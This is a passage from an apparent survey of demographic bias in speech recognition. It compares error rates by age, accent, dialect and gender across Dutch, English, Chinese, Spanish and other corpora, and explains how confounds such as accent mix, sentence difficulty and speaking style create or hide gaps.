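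Children also have higher-pitched voices. Feng, Kudina and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, add that children articulate less accurately and speak more slowly and at a less steady pace. In old age, the condition of the voice matters more than the size of the vocal tract. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, list the usual signs of an ageing voice: a weaker, breathy or hoarse voice, tremor and slower articulation.

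There is little reason to expect error rates to change with age between these two stages. The vocal tract stops growing around the end of adolescence, and most people's voices show few signs of ageing before about 60. A healthy 30-year-old and a healthy 45-year-old who say the same words into the same microphone should get about the same error rate. Speakers' voices are therefore unlikely to be the cause of an odd result for a middle-aged group, such as the Fair-Speech result for ages 31 to 45.

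Results on English recordings made to test the voice control of Sonos loudspeakers fit this expectation. *Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Saha, Bao and Patwari, 2026) tested two models that write down individual speech sounds instead of words. People aged 42 to 54 had lower error rates than those aged 17 to 28 and those aged 9 to 16. Some differences were statistically significant, but all were small.

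### Dutch speakers from 7 to over 65

The most detailed figures by age come from Jasmin, the Dutch corpus that Patel and colleagues also used. Feng and colleagues trained a recogniser on 483 hours of speech by people aged 18 to 65 from the Netherlands, then tested it on recordings of Jasmin's speakers reading aloud and talking to a machine. The table gives the WER for each group.

| Group | Reading, female | Reading, male | To a machine, female | To a machine, male |
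|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native children, 7–11 | 34.8% | 35.7% | 43.5% | 43.3% |
| Native teenagers, 12–16 | 16.5% | 20.1% | 34.4% | 36.2% |
| Native adults, 65 and over | 22.3% | 27.9% | 37.8% | 42.5% |
| Non-native children, 7–16 | 54.3% | 55.9% | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| Non-native adults, 18–60 | 57.3% | 56.1% | 61.2% | 61.5% |

On read speech, the error rate for native speakers was 35.3% for children, 18.4% for teenagers and 24.2% for older adults. When people talked to a machine, every group's error rate rose but the age gaps shrank, with the gap between children and teenagers falling from 17 points to 8. Among non-native speakers, age made almost no difference.

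Feng and colleagues write that the recogniser did better on female speech in every group, but their table shows two small exceptions, native children talking to a machine and non-native adults reading. Among native speakers, the gender gap was smallest in children, whose voices differ least between girls and boys, and largest in people over 65, a group with 45 women but only 23 men.

Jasmin contains no native speakers between 17 and 64, so this "age gap" is between older people and teenagers. The error rates for reading show that the gap also comes largely from one part of the country.

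| Region of the Netherlands | Teenagers | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|
| West | 19.3% | 20.8% |
| Transitional | 22.9% | 23.7% |
| North | 16.8% | 17.0% |
| South | 17.9% | 35.7% |

Outside the south, older readers' error rates were within 1.5 points of the teenagers'. In the south their rate was twice as high, and those recordings came from 16 people. Feng and colleagues infer that older people have stronger regional accents, and found that the recogniser often misrecognised the southern pronunciation of the throat sound written as "g" or "ch" in Dutch. Accent does not explain the whole gap, because older speakers in the west and the transitional region also did 4 to 5 points worse than teenagers when talking to a machine. The team listened to some of the older readers with error rates above 50% and found that they did not articulate well, possibly because they were over 75.

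The same recogniser gave the opposite result in Belgium, where Flemish readers over 65 had a WER of 29.9% and Flemish teenagers 40.5%. That recogniser was trained without any Flemish, but newer systems show the same pattern. Zhang, De Valck and Scharenborg (2026), in *Speech recognition performance disparities between Dutch diverse speaker groups*, tested 12 recognisers on Jasmin, nine from Google, Microsoft, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI and three they trained themselves. On read speech from the Netherlands, all 12 made significantly more errors for older adults than for teenagers. On read speech from Flanders, 11 of the 12 made fewer errors for older adults, six of them significantly. Flemish voices age as Dutch ones do, so ageing voices alone cannot explain the Dutch gap.

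The results for children are more consistent. On read speech, all 12 systems had higher error rates for children than for any other group of native speakers, in both countries. The results for conversation with a machine are less clear. In the Netherlands, seven of the 12 systems made more errors for older adults than for children, according to the table in Zhang and colleagues' paper, although the researchers write that children had the highest error rates here too. Only three of the 12 differences were significant, and in two of those the error rate was higher for children.

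The largest age gap in the whole study was 16.1 points. The largest gap between native and non-native speakers was 41.4 points.

### What happens after training on older voices

Developers can try to close an age gap by training a recogniser on more speech from the ages it recognises poorly. In 2025, fine-tuning Whisper on Jasmin's own recordings of children, older people and non-native speakers lowered its WER by 65% to 81%, depending on the group. Reductions this large show that most of the errors on young and old voices were avoidable. But a model fine-tuned on Jasmin also learns the corpus's reading texts, microphones and transcription conventions, so some of the improvement may be unrelated to age.

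Van Dijk, Kuiper and colleagues (2025), in *Out of the Box, into the Clinic?*, tested the version for older people on new recordings. Ten volunteers aged 65 or over, from a panel at a Dutch hospital, each talked for five to ten minutes to a chatbot that asks about health and daily life. The researchers also used 200 Common Voice recordings of Dutch people aged 60 or over reading sentences. The error rates in the table don't count differences in capitals, punctuation or sounds such as "uh".

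| Model | Chatbot conversation | Common Voice reading |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 6% | 3% |
| Voxtral Mini | 9% | 4% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 10% | 4% |
| Whisper fine-tuned on older Dutch speakers | 14% | 7% |

The fine-tuned model did worse than all three general ones. The comparison somewhat favours Whisper large-v3, because van Dijk and colleagues made their reference transcripts by correcting its output, and people correcting a transcript tend to leave doubtful words as they are. This bias cannot explain why the other two general models also did better than the fine-tuned one. The large gain on Jasmin did not carry over to other older people.

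On a stricter score that counts capitals and punctuation, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 4% on the older readers. Its developers report the same figure for Dutch readers of all ages in Common Voice. When older people talked to a chatbot, the strict rate tripled to 12%, but no younger people did this task, so nobody knows how much of the increase is due to age. Another likely cause is that the replies were short, at 3.4 seconds on average, and a recogniser has little context for a reply of one or two words. One person said "gaat wel" ("it's okay") and Whisper large-v2 produced a ten-word Dutch sentence thanking the viewer for watching, for a WER of 500%. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, all 12 recognisers had higher error rates on sentences of fewer than five words.

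### Gender gaps at different ages

If boys' and girls' voices diverge during adolescence, the gender gap in errors could change with age. *Group Fairness in Multilingual Speech Recognition Models* (Van Zee, van Zee and Søgaard, 2024) looked for this change in Common Voice with eight models from the Whisper and MMS families. Women's and men's error rates differed significantly in 29% of all the paper's comparisons, which included some on VoxPopuli. Men had the higher error rate in 17% of comparisons and women in 11%.

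Significant gender gaps were most common among young speakers, usually with more errors for young men. The Dutch results partly fit this pattern. In the table from Feng and colleagues, the WER for read speech was 3.6 points higher for boys than for girls at ages 12 to 16, compared with 0.9 points at ages 7 to 11. The only significant gender gap that Zhang and colleagues found in their Dutch comparisons, which they call negligible, also involved more errors for teenage boys.

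Van Zee and colleagues report how many age gaps were statistically significant but not how large they were, which makes their evidence weaker than it looks. A gap of a given size is more likely to reach significance in an age band with more recordings, so the number of significant gaps in each band depends partly on who volunteered for Common Voice.

They also divided 1,829 Spanish speakers by dialect, gender and age. Whisper had no overall gender gap in Spanish, but it did worse on Mexican women under 40, Andean men under 40 and River Plate women in their sixties. No single theory of ageing predicts this combination. If there were six age bands, for example, then seven dialects and two genders would give 84 groups averaging about 22 people, and a few would stand out by chance.

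*The Balancing Act* (Kulkarni, Qureshi and colleagues, 2024) tested Portuguese speech recognition on 740 recordings from Brazil. Everyone read the same passage of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot* for about two minutes, so differences in wording cannot explain the differences in errors. Three versions of Whisper made more errors as speakers got older, with a marked difference between people up to 36 and those over 36. The error rate of MMS stayed below 25% in every age band and varied little.

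The two models thus disagreed about the effect of age on the same recordings. Poor microphones among the older speakers could explain this only if they raised Whisper's error rate more than MMS's. Reading speed is another possibility. Whisper cuts long audio into 30-second pieces, so a slow reader's passage has more cuts and more silence, during which Whisper can output words that nobody said. The rise begins at 37, which is too early for ageing voices to explain it. The data also show very little about old age, since only eight of the 740 recordings came from people aged 61 or over.

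The Whisper models made more errors for women than for men, and men again tended to have lower error rates when Kulkarni and colleagues split the age bands by gender. For MMS, the gender difference was not significant.

Kulkarni and colleagues then tried to balance the groups by oversampling, which adds copies or imitations of the recordings from small groups. Plain copying turned the eight recordings of the oldest speakers into 285. For Whisper's large model, it also lowered the gender gap's p-value (the probability of seeing a gap that large by chance) from 0.0002 to about 10⁻¹⁷, because the test treated every copy as a new recording. A second method, SMOTE, creates artificial data points between similar real ones. With these added, the gender and age gaps mostly disappeared, and the team concludes that oversampling reduces bias. But the artificial data changed only the measurement, since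 Whisper's transcripts of the real recordings contained the same errors as before.

### Hand-picked older voices in English and Chinese

Many older people have stronger dialects than younger people, as in the south of the Netherlands, as well as different voices. Tay and colleagues tried to remove such non-voice differences when they built WildASR, a benchmark that tests recognisers under difficult conditions. For its older group, they took recordings of English speakers aged 50 or over and older Chinese speakers from existing collections. They listened to the recordings and kept those whose main peculiarity was the sound of an ageing voice. The table gives WER for English and CER for Chinese.

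| Recogniser | English, older | English, children | Chinese, older | Chinese, children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.2% | 21.7% | 34.0% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.7% | 18.2% | 41.4% | 55.3% |
| Scribe V1 | 0.8% | 29.3% | 42.3% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 1.1% | 29.4% | 36.0% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 1.5% | 26.7% | 18.6% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.8% | 25.1% | 52.6% | 58.6% |
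| Nova 2 | 2.9% | 27.4% | 51.6% | 54.4% |

If a recogniser fails on recordings selected in this way, the cause is probably the condition of the voice rather than dialect. But the selected speakers do not represent older people in general, because the selection leaves out everyone whose voice has aged well. Suppose a quarter of people over 65 have clearly aged voices and a WER of 20%, while the rest have the same 8% as younger adults. The average for the age group is then 11%, 3 points above younger adults. A benchmark containing only the clearly aged voices would show a gap of 12 points.

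WildASR's selection can also understate the error rates that older users experience, because some of them speak a strong dialect and the selection excludes the errors that dialect causes.

English showed hardly any age effect. The seven systems had an average error rate of 1.3% on the older speakers, compared with 4.1% on ordinary clean recordings from Fleurs. So modern recognisers can accurately transcribe voices that listeners chose for their signs of age, at least in short read sentences.

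The high Chinese figures are harder to interpret. The older Chinese speakers were recorded in conversation, so their test differs from the English one in speaking style as well as language. WildASR also has no younger speakers from the same collections, so its error rates don't measure age gaps. All the systems except Qwen2-Audio did about as badly on Chinese with regional accents, which suggests that they are generally weak on Chinese that isn't standard, clearly read speech.

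Some of the systems are language models that need a written instruction to transcribe, and the wording of that instruction can affect the error rate more than the speaker's age does. Tay and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro ten versions of the same request. The standard deviation of its error rate across the versions was 46.1 points for children speaking Chinese and 8.3 points for older Chinese speakers. In English, it was at most 0.6 points.

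Children's speech remained difficult for every system in both languages. To find out why, Tay and colleagues had a speech synthesiser say the English children's sentences in a childlike voice. Whisper's WER was 3.7% on the synthetic speech and 21.7% on the real children's speech. The wording cannot explain this gap, because the sentences were the same, and the synthetic voices also imitated the children's high pitch. The researchers point to features the synthesiser did not copy, such as hesitations and unstable articulation. Synthetic audio also has no background noise, which may account for part of the difference.

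Results by age are scarce in most other languages. WildASR includes Japanese and Korean but doesn't test them by age, because Tay and colleagues found too few good recordings of children and older people. *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), a newer benchmark, also limits its tests of children and older people to English and Chinese. For Arabic, Feng and colleagues cite a study that found lower error rates for speakers under 30 than for those over 30.

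### Human listeners as a baseline

A high error rate for children may mean that the recogniser handles children badly, or that their recordings are hard for anyone to understand. Researchers can separate these explanations by asking people to transcribe the same audio. Mumbling, noise and a poor microphone hinder the listeners too, so their errors give an estimate of how hard the recordings are. The part of a gap that belongs to the recogniser is then

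excess gap = (recogniser's gap between the groups) − (listeners' gap between the groups)

Suppose a recogniser gets 20% of children's words wrong and 10% of adults'. If listeners get 15% and 5% wrong, their gap is also 10 points, so the excess is zero. If listeners get 5% wrong for both groups, the whole gap comes from the recogniser.

Huisman (2026), in *Comparing Human Listeners and Dutch ASR on Transcribing Child Speech*, shows how to build a human baseline. She chose 40 clips from the Jasmin corpus of children aged 7 to 11 talking to a machine, split equally by gender and age, with varied sentence lengths. Twenty native Dutch listeners, ten of them parents or carers of a child, played each clip once and typed what they heard. Huisman corrected obvious typing errors, then scored the listeners and two recognisers against the same reference transcripts.

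The recognisers did about as well as the human listeners on these clips. Parents and carers did no better than the other listeners, and there was no clear trend between ages 7 and 11. But the study included no adult speakers, so it does not measure the excess gap between children and adults.

*Benchmarking Human and Automatic Speech Recognition of Diverse Speech* (Huisman, Popa and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to older Dutch adults and Flemish speakers. The recognisers performed similarly to native listeners and sometimes better, and Google's telephone model did best among them. The small remaining differences between people and machines were related to the speaker's age and accent and the length of the utterance. If this holds up, much of the age gap in Jasmin reflects recordings that are hard for people as well as machines. *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in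 Noisy Conditions* (University of Zurich, 2025) also describes systems that match human listeners in noise and sometimes surpass them.

WildASR suggests the opposite. Human annotators averaged a 4.7% error rate on its recordings, far below the recognisers' rates for children in either language. But that average covers the whole benchmark, and Tay and colleagues give no separate figure for children or older people.

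The choice of clips and the rules for listeners may explain part of the disagreement. Huisman left out utterances of fewer than five words, which are hardest for recognisers, along with unclear recordings and words that do not exist in Dutch. Her listeners could not replay a clip, so long sentences tested their memory as well as their hearing. Huisman, Popa and colleagues also compared the recognisers' results on their selected clips with those on the full Jasmin test sets, and found that the choice of test set affected how well the systems did relative to people.

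Listeners are not a neutral standard either. People who seldom hear an accent may make the same mistakes as a recogniser trained on little of it. The excess gap would then be zero, even though both transcribe those speakers poorly.

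## How large are accent gaps, and how do they distort comparisons by gender and age?

Accent usually affects error rates more than gender or age does. In the Dutch tests by Zhang and colleagues, the largest gap between native and non-native speakers was more than twice the largest age gap. An accent gap that large can produce a false gender or age gap if one group in a test set contains more speakers with an accent the system recognizes poorly.

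A regional accent is the way native speakers from one place pronounce their language. A second-language accent carries over sounds and rhythms from the speaker's mother tongue. A dialect differs in vocabulary and grammar as well as pronunciation. Some speakers of African American English, for example, say "she happy" where most other Americans say "she's happy".

### Black and white speakers in five commercial systems

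The best-known study of a dialect gap is now mainly of historical interest, but its methods are still useful. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. Averaged over the five systems, WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. WER exceeded 50%, one possible threshold for an unusable transcript, on 23% of the Black speakers' recordings and 1.6% of the white speakers'.

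The interviews came from two separate collections, so the Black and white speakers could have differed in age and gender too. Koenecke and colleagues dealt with this by propensity-score matching. A propensity score is the probability that someone belongs to one of two groups, estimated from their other characteristics. In this case a logistic regression estimated

propensity score = P(Black speaker | age, gender, length of recording)

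The researchers paired each recording of a Black speaker with a recording of a white speaker that had nearly the same score and was not already paired, and dropped recordings without a close match. This reduced about 8,800 recordings to 2,141 pairs. The paired recordings of Black and white speakers had very similar distributions of age, gender and length, so these factors can't explain much of the gap.

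Matching doesn't adjust for characteristics left out of the score. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so part of the gap could be regional. To check, a linguist listened to 150 recordings of Black speakers, 50 from each of three places, and counted the features of African American English in their pronunciation and grammar. Dividing this count by the number of words gives the dialect density.

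| Place | Speakers | Dialect density | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 0.19 | 38% |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 0.088 | 31% |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 0.047 | 20% |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | not measured | 18% |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | not measured | 15% |

Error rates rose with dialect density. The Black speakers in Rochester, who used few dialect features, had nearly the same median WER as the white speakers in Sacramento. Both findings support the view that dialect is the main cause of the gap, although three places is a small sample and the Princeville interviewers had recorded on cassette tape.

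Koenecke and colleagues then tried to find out whether the systems had trouble with the words or with the pronunciation. Recognisers of that time typically combined an acoustic model, which matched sounds, with a language model, which predicted likely words. If Black speakers' wording were harder to predict, the language model could be at fault. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, roughly the number of plausible next words at each point in a text:

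perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each word, given the words before it)

The companies' language models were not public, so the researchers used three public ones. With GPT-2, perplexity was 45 for the Black speakers' words and 55 for the white speakers', and it was also lower for the Black speakers with the other two models. The Black speakers' wording was therefore easier to predict on average, partly because they used fewer different words. But some dialect constructions were much harder to predict. The perplexity of "he a pastor" was 305, compared with 67 for "he's a pastor".

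As a last test, the team compared 206 short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. Averaged across the five systems, the WER was about 19% for the Black speakers and 10% for the white speakers. The ratio is about the same as in the full data, but the absolute gap is about 10 points instead of 16 because the phrases were easier for everyone. Since the words were identical, the difference must come from how people said them or how interviewers recorded them. Koenecke and colleagues conclude that the acoustic models caused the gap, probably because they were trained on too little audio from Black speakers.

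### Pronunciation and grammar in African American English

In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Hamid Mojarad and Kevin Tang separately measured the effects of one pronunciation feature and one grammatical feature of the dialect. Speakers drop the last consonant of a cluster, so that "test" sounds like "tes", and they leave out "is" or "are". The test set had 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers, taken from the same collection of interviews as Koenecke's Black speakers. Mojarad and Tang tested the smallest English version of Whisper and four older open models.

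Utterances with a missing "is" or "are" had a WER 9.7 to 13.6 points higher than utterances that included the verb. Dropped consonants made the recognisers more likely to get the affected word wrong, but raised the utterance's WER by 3.2 points at most. For four of the five systems, this increase disappeared when the analysis counted each utterance only once.

The study also tested whether each feature makes the other's effect worse, since an error on one word can cause a recogniser to get neighbouring words wrong. It found no sign of this, and the two effects added up. However, the estimates are imprecise enough that the combined effect could be about eight points smaller than the sum or four points larger.

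The contrast between grammar and pronunciation may be exaggerated, because the labels for dropped consonants were unreliable. Software assigned them by comparing the audio with dictionary pronunciations. On 2,714 test words, two human annotators agreed with each other only 60% of the time, and the software's labels matched one annotator's 64% of the time and the other's 41%. Wrong labels mix utterances that have dropped consonants with those that don't, which shrinks the measured difference between them. The labels for missing verbs were much better because people checked them by hand, but utterances with a missing verb probably contain other dialect features too, and these may account for some of the 10 to 14 points.

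These results are compatible with Koenecke's conclusion that pronunciation was to blame. In the recordings Koenecke's linguist coded, an average passage of 47 words had 3.5 dialect features of pronunciation and 0.5 of grammar. A missing verb may cause more errors each time it occurs, but pronunciation features cause more in total because they are seven times as common.

Within each family of models, the larger or better-trained version made fewer errors overall, but the effect of the two features did not consistently shrink. Mojarad and Tang did not test any of the strongest current systems, so the size of the effects in those systems is unknown.

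### Have newer systems closed the gap?

If accent gaps came only from a shortage of data, they should shrink as developers train on more speech. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* with 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025. They used eight datasets of accented English from four collections that the systems' developers had not used for testing. In each dataset, they calculated the gap as the WER for the accent with the highest average WER minus the WER for a standard accent, either American or southern British.

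Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 points for Irish speakers to 26 points for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight datasets, and in one of them, the Irish dataset, it widened again with each of the latest releases.

Progress was also uneven. Metzger and colleagues averaged the increase in WER across all pairs of systems in which the later one did worse.

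| Test speech | Accent with the highest WER | Average increase, that accent (points) | Average increase, standard accent (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short test sentences, list 2 | Nkore (Uganda) | 14.1 | 2.7 |
| Short test sentences, list 1 | Nkore (Uganda) | 11.8 | 2.3 |
| Sentences from old books | Vietnamese | 11.4 | 3.9 |
| Story told from memory or pictures | Korean | 9.8 | 7.5 |
| Declaration of Human Rights | Cantonese | 3.8 | 1.2 |
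| *The Little Prince* | Vietnamese | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| British and Irish sentences | Irish | 16.5 | 8.4 |
| "Please call Stella" passage | Korean | 11.7 | 11.6 |

The difference between the accents was statistically significant in the first six rows. The largest single increase was 65 points, for Nkore speakers, from a version of Whisper to MMS, the next system in the series.

MMS came from a different company, whose main aim was to cover more languages, so the finding doesn't show one product getting worse. The choice of accent also inflates the contrast, because the researchers picked the accent with the highest error rate from as many as 22, and a high error rate has more room to move up and down than one near zero. The finding still matters to anyone replacing one recogniser with another, because the new system may match the old one on standard American speech but do far worse on other accents.

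One reason, Metzger and colleagues suggest, is that developers often don't test a range of accents, so they can miss it when a new model handles one badly. Only 12 of the 61 tests that developers reported for these systems used data chosen to include several accents.

### Native speakers, non-native speakers and regions

The size of an accent gap depends heavily on which accents go into each group. Among native speakers, regional gaps can be small. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), a literature review, describes a Washington Post test in which 100 people in 20 American cities gave voice commands to smart speakers. Google's speaker was 3% less likely to respond accurately to southern accents than to western ones.

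Second-language accents make more difference. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 current systems on 230 clips from online videos, ten for each of 23 English accents. The gap between native and non-native speakers ranged from 2.15 points for ElevenLabs' Scribe to 8.04 points for AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. Many systems did worst on accents from countries such as India, Nigeria and the Philippines, where English is widely used as a second language. The ten best systems had WERs of 6.6% to 13.0% on these accents and 4.4% to 7.0% on native speech.

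Ayllon and colleagues also compared standard American English with all other accents together. The gap was smaller because the second group combined non-native speakers with native speakers from other regions, whom the systems transcribe well. They therefore argue that comparing native with non-native speakers is more informative.

The data can support that broad split better than any ranking of individual accents, because each accent has only ten clips and everyone in the videos says something different. Google's Gemini model labeled the accents and human raters corrected the labels, so they record what an accent sounded like and may not match the speaker's first language. Hume AI, which made the benchmark, also sells voice technology.

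Further training can remove a large part of the gap. *Towards Fair ASR for Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (Swain, Maji and colleagues, 2025) used conversations between speakers with 26 varieties of English. The released large version of Whisper had an average WER of 58.3%, and the best and worst groups were 114 points apart. The worst group's WER was therefore above 100%, so some of the errors must be inserted words. Ordinary fine-tuning on speech from the same collection reduced the average to 26.7% and the spread to 30.1 points. A method that gave extra weight to the worst-served group lowered the average to 24.1% but left the spread at 30.8 points.

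The ranking of accents in that study is hard to explain by the speakers' native languages. Italian and Romanian are closely related, yet the error rates for their speakers' English differed by nearly 20 points. As with the gender gaps that reverse between related languages, the results may depend more on which people were recorded than on their native language.

### Accent and dialect in other languages

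Most research on accent gaps concerns English, but other languages have them too. YouTube offers a single setting for Spanish captions, although Spanish is an official language in 21 countries. *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (Jimenez and Kern, 2026) tested that setting on seven Latin American dialects. WER ranged from 16% for Puerto Rican women to 24% for Argentinian speakers.

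The Puerto Rican result is surprising, because Caribbean speakers tend to talk fast and often weaken or drop the "s" at the end of a syllable. The recording locations may partly explain it. Argentinians, Chileans, Colombians and Peruvians recorded their sentences in their home countries, while Puerto Ricans and Venezuelans did so in New York, San Francisco and London. People living abroad may use a less local accent, especially when reading aloud. The Mexican speech came from TEDx talks, so its error rate isn't comparable with the others.

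Jimenez and Kern also cite a recogniser built for Algerian Arabic, whose accuracy ranged from 67% for speakers from Ghardaïa to 100% for speakers from Jijel. Perfect accuracy suggests that the test was small or easy, but the range is wide. Mojarad and Tang summarise a study of Irish in which a recogniser trained on equal amounts of each dialect still had unequal error rates. They also cite work on Dutch and Mandarin in which differences in pronunciation explained only a fraction of the gaps between groups.

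### Gender gaps that change with the accent

In Koenecke's data, the gender gap was much larger among Black speakers (41% WER for men and 30% for women) than among white speakers (21% for men and 17% for women). The matching did not make the men and women within each race comparable, but a regression that adjusted for age and recording length showed the same pattern.

Dialect explains some of this. The Black men used it more heavily than the Black women, with a dialect density of 0.13 compared with 0.096. Between Rochester and Princeville, density rose by 0.143 and the median WER by 18 points. At that rate, a difference of 0.034 would account for about 4 of the 11 points between Black men and women, though this estimate is very rough.

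The direction of the gap can also change. Jimenez and Kern reprint results for British and Irish dialects from an earlier study of Google's and Amazon's systems. The table gives the WER for five of the nine dialects.

| Dialect | Google, women | Google, men | Amazon, women | Amazon, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfast | 19% | 21% | 56% | 34% |
| Cambridge | 16% | 11% | 40% | 37% |
| Dublin | 12% | 17% | 30% | 44% |
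| London West Indian | 10% | 18% | 22% | 21% |
| Newcastle | 17% | 15% | 39% | 26% |

Amazon's and Google's systems both made more errors for women in Newcastle and for men in Dublin. In Belfast, Amazon's system did far worse on women, while Google's did slightly worse on men. A study of only one of these cities, or only one of the systems, could have reported a gender gap in either direction.

*Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025) tested five systems on 24 non-native speakers, who came from six first-language groups, and on four Americans. Everyone read the same 100 sentences, so differences in wording cannot affect the result. Among Vietnamese speakers, the match error rate, which includes insertions in the denominator and so cannot exceed 100%, was 18.1% for men and 10.5% for women. Among Spanish speakers, it was 8.4% for men and 4.1% for women. Across all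 28 people, it was 6.9% for men and 5.3% for women, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Almost all of that overall difference comes from the Vietnamese and Spanish speakers. The average weights the seven language groups equally, so the Vietnamese gap of 7.6 points contributes 1.1 points and the Spanish gap of 4.3 points contributes 0.6. Allowing for rounding, these add up to the full 1.6 points, so the other five groups have no gap on average.

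Each language group had only two men and two women. A single Vietnamese man with an unusually strong accent could produce the Vietnamese gap, and with it most of the overall gap. Metzger and colleagues also found Vietnamese to be the hardest accent in recordings of old books, but their Vietnamese recordings came from the same four speakers. Few studies examine combinations of traits, as Patel and colleagues note, and those that do quickly end up with too few speakers in each group.

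### How an uneven accent mix produces a gap

Accent can also create a gender gap where none exists. Suppose a recogniser gets 5% of native speakers' words wrong and 13% of non-native speakers', and does equally well on women and men within each group. If 10% of the women in a test set are non-native and 40% of the men, women average 5.8% and men 8.2%. This is a composition effect: the gap arises only because the two groups contain different mixtures of accents. Its size is

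false gap = (difference in the share of non-native speakers) × (gap between non-native and native speakers)

The false gap therefore varies between recognisers even on the same recordings. With the accent gaps that Ayllon and colleagues measured, this test set would make men's error rate look 0.6 points too high for Scribe and 2.4 points too high for Universal-3 Pro. Real gender gaps are often no bigger than these errors. Whisper's average gender gap, for example, was about one point on both Fleurs and Common Voice.

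An uneven mix can also hide a real gap. In the next example, also invented, women's error rate is two points higher than men's among native speakers and among non-native speakers, but the pooled rates are equal.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| WER, native speakers | 6% | 4% |
| WER, non-native speakers | 14% | 12% |
| Share of non-native speakers | 10% | 35% |
| WER, everyone | 6.8% | 6.8% |

Accent can distort age comparisons in the same way. If a corpus's young speakers were students from many countries and its older speakers all came from one town, young voices would look hard to recognise. In the Dutch recordings, accent instead made older voices look harder to recognise, because much of the higher error rate for older readers came from speakers with southern accents.

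One way to avoid composition effects is to compare people who differ in a single trait. *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings of self-supervised speech recognition* (2026) does this with the Sonos voice-control recordings. It merges six American regional dialects into one native group, then keeps only speakers who belong to the most common group on every trait except the one under study. A comparison of women and men, for instance, would use only native adults. This excludes less common combinations, such as older women with a foreign accent, from the analysis.

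This method needs labels that describe accent accurately, and many labels don't. Saha and colleagues point out that the "Asian" and "Latino" groups in their American data consist of non-native speakers, so what looks like an ethnic gap may be a second-language gap. Even a correct label doesn't show how strong an accent is. The Black men and women in the study by Koenecke and colleagues would have had the same dialect label, yet the men used about a third more dialect features per word. Dialect density measures that difference, but a trained listener has to mark every feature by hand, and Koenecke and colleagues had this done for only 150 recordings.

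## Which differences between the recordings can create or hide a gap?

Besides speaker traits such as accent, two groups can differ in features of the test set, such as the sentences, microphones, labels and transcripts. Any of these can be a confound. As with accent, the size of the distortion is the difference in how common the factor is in the two groups, multiplied by its effect on errors.

### Sentence difficulty

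Recognisers make more errors on rare words and names because their training data contains few examples of them. They often output a more common word that sounds similar. Very short sentences are also hard to recognise. If women's and men's recordings contain different proportions of these words and sentences, their error rates will differ even if the recogniser handles their voices equally well.

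Giving people prepared sentences does not guarantee that women and men read similar material. *Open-Source High Quality Speech Datasets for Basque, Catalan and Galician* (Kjartansson, Gutkin and colleagues, 2020) describes recordings of 132 volunteers. Some sentences came from Wikipedia, and others from templates filled with the names of people, places and businesses. In each language, women's and men's sentences had almost the same average length, but that does not show how many names each group read.

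A few unusual items can also have a large effect on a group's error rate. One Basque item is a nine-digit telephone number, spelled out in words joined by hyphens. If the scoring program deletes the hyphens, the reference becomes one long word, and a recogniser that correctly writes nine separate numbers gets a WER of 900%. Three extra items like this per thousand recordings would add 2.7 percentage points to a group's error rate if the analyst averages the WERs of individual recordings.

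Some checks need only the transcript and the length of the audio. *Factors affecting ASR performance* (2026), a study of Indian languages, uses average word length, words per minute and the duration of each recording. The totals in Kjartansson and colleagues' data imply that Galician women read about 11% faster than Galician men, while Catalan women read about 10% slower than Catalan men. With only 10 Galician and 16 Catalan men, a few unusually fast or slow readers could cause these differences.

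Such simple measures leave most of the difficulty unexplained. Cheng and colleagues found that demographic and acoustic factors accounted for 4% of the variation in WER and 1.2% of the variation in CER. They attribute the rest to chance or to features of the language that they did not measure. A small imbalance in wording can therefore produce a gap as large as many real ones.

### Speaking style and role

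People who speak without a script hesitate, restart sentences and run words together. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the best current system on a public leaderboard has a WER of about 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech. *Vimarsha* (2026), a benchmark for Indian languages, found that speaking style had the strongest effect of the factors it examined. Google's Gemini Pro had a WER of nearly 39% on conversation and 22% on read speech. At those rates, if 60% of the men's recordings and 50% of the women's were conversations and the rest were read speech, the difference in speaking style alone would make the men's WER 1.7 points higher. For the benchmark's most accurate system, I-Conf, WER varied by less than 2 points across age, area and gender.

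A speaker's role also matters, since a newsreader has a script and years of practice, while a guest may have neither. In *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019) trained a recogniser on about 100 hours of prepared speech from French radio and television. They tested it on 70 hours that also included debates and entertainment shows. The average WER was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men.

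The researchers then divided the speakers by role. They defined anchors as people with more than 1% of a show's speaking turns and more than 1% of its speaking time, and occasional speakers as people below both limits. The table gives median error rates.

| Speech compared | Women | Men | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29% | 25% | Yes |
| Occasional speakers | 39% | 29% | Yes |
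| Anchors | 21% | 21% | No |
| Spontaneous speech | 61% | 37% | Yes |
| Prepared speech | 18% | 21% | No |

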